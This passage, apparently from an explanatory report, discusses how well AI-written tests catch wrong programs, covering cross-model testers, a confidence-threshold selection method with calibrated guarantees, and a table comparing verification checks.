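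GPT-4o probably wrote the programs too, because the results with its tests almost exactly match the paper's separate results for GPT-4o's AtCoder programs. If so, GPT-4o's tests of its own code were better than Qwen3-Coder's tests of that code and worse than Claude's. Which model wrote the tests seems to matter more than whether it also wrote the program. Since people supplied the expected outputs, the comparison covers inputs that the tests miss, but not misreadings of the problem that the code and tests share.

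AceCoder shows the limits of mixing models. It used Claude to write the tests and Qwen to write the program that checked them, yet it accepted nearly a third of wrong programs because its tests were small. If Claude and Qwen misread a problem in the same way, only tests based on the misreading pass the check.

Models from different companies are not fully independent either, as the multiple-choice results of Kim and colleagues showed. None of these experiments, including the round-robin by Holloway and colleagues, directly compares testers from the programmer's own model family with equally strong testers from other families. Until such a comparison exists, it is safer to choose the tester that catches the most known wrong programs than to choose one by its developer.

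### Leaving out doubtful programs

A developer can also discard programs that are likely to be wrong without identifying the errors. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2026) describes a system that gives each program a confidence score and withholds those below a threshold. The default score is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the program's tokens.

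Setting the threshold requires a calibration set of problems with reference solutions. A fuzzer generates at least 600 inputs per problem, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The system then looks for the lowest threshold that is guaranteed to keep the share of incorrect programs among those accepted below a target, such as 30%.

Suppose the model writes 500 programs for the calibration set. At one threshold, 300 are accepted, and 54 (18%) of those are wrong. The true share could be higher than in this sample, with a statistical upper limit of about 24% after allowing for the search over several thresholds. The method adds five percentage points in case the generated tests have marked some wrong programs as correct. The total is about 29%, so the threshold meets the 30% target.

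The system guarantees that, with at least 90% probability over the choice of calibration problems, the wrong share will not exceed the calculated limit. If no threshold reaches the target, the system reports the lowest limit it can guarantee. The table shows GPT-4o's results, averaged over repeated random splits of each collection into calibration and test problems.

| Collection | Target | Wrong share before selection | Wrong share among accepted | Programs accepted |
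|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30% | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29% | 30% | almost all |
| HumanEval | 30% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Mercury | 30% | 17% | 17% | almost all |

On APPS, the system withheld two thirds of the programs, which halved the share of wrong ones among the rest. GPT-4o already met the targets on MBPP and Mercury, so the system had little to withhold. GPT-4o also met the target on HumanEval, yet the system still withheld 84% of the programs. HumanEval has only 164 problems, which probably made the calibration set too small to guarantee, without a strict threshold, that fewer than 30% of the remaining programs would be wrong.

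By default, Jeong and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes at least 65% of the generated tests, which is far too lenient for a training filter. A stricter rule might have given similar results, because their pass@1 figures on APPS imply almost the same share of wrong programs as the lenient rule does, both before selection (44%) and afterwards (23%). But the guarantee applies only to the lenient definition. A developer can set a stricter one, and the system may then have to withhold more programs to meet the same target.

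The guarantee also assumes that the new problems and programs come from the same source as the calibration set. Fine-tuning breaks this assumption because it changes the model's programs and its confidence in them. A developer would have to recalibrate after each round of rejection sampling, or after every step of reinforcement learning. Calibrating on easy problems with known solutions and then accepting programs for harder ones would also break the assumption.

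A model can be confident in a misreading of the problem, so some programs that share an error with their tests will score above the threshold. Checking the calibration set against reference solutions shows how common such programs are, but not which new programs contain the error. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish scattered mistakes from errors concentrated on a few kinds of problem, which can do more harm in training.

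### What each check can catch

The table compares the checks by the three failures that let a wrong program through. The last row shows a human reference solution for comparison.

| Check | Missing input | Wrong expected output | Misread task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force program | Needs good small inputs; a large input can catch slow programs | Corrects many algorithmic mistakes on small inputs | Usually repeats the misreading |
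| Majority vote on outputs | Adds no inputs | Removes occasional slips | Fails when most attempts misread the task |
| Cross-check between programs and tests | Adds no inputs | Removes tests that contradict the chosen program | Keeps tests that share the program's misreading |
| Programs from paraphrased descriptions | Needs inputs on which the programs differ | Can reveal disagreement | Can catch misreadings caused by the wording |
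| Property-based test | Covers whatever the generator produces | Needs no exact output | The rule may contain the misreading |
| Another model as tester | May add inputs the first model forgot | May correct mistakes the models don't share | Helps if the other model reads the task correctly |
| Confidence threshold | May withhold the program | May withhold the program | Accepts confident misreadings |
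| Human reference solution | Adds no inputs | Corrects the output if the solution is right | Exposes the misreading on inputs where it matters |
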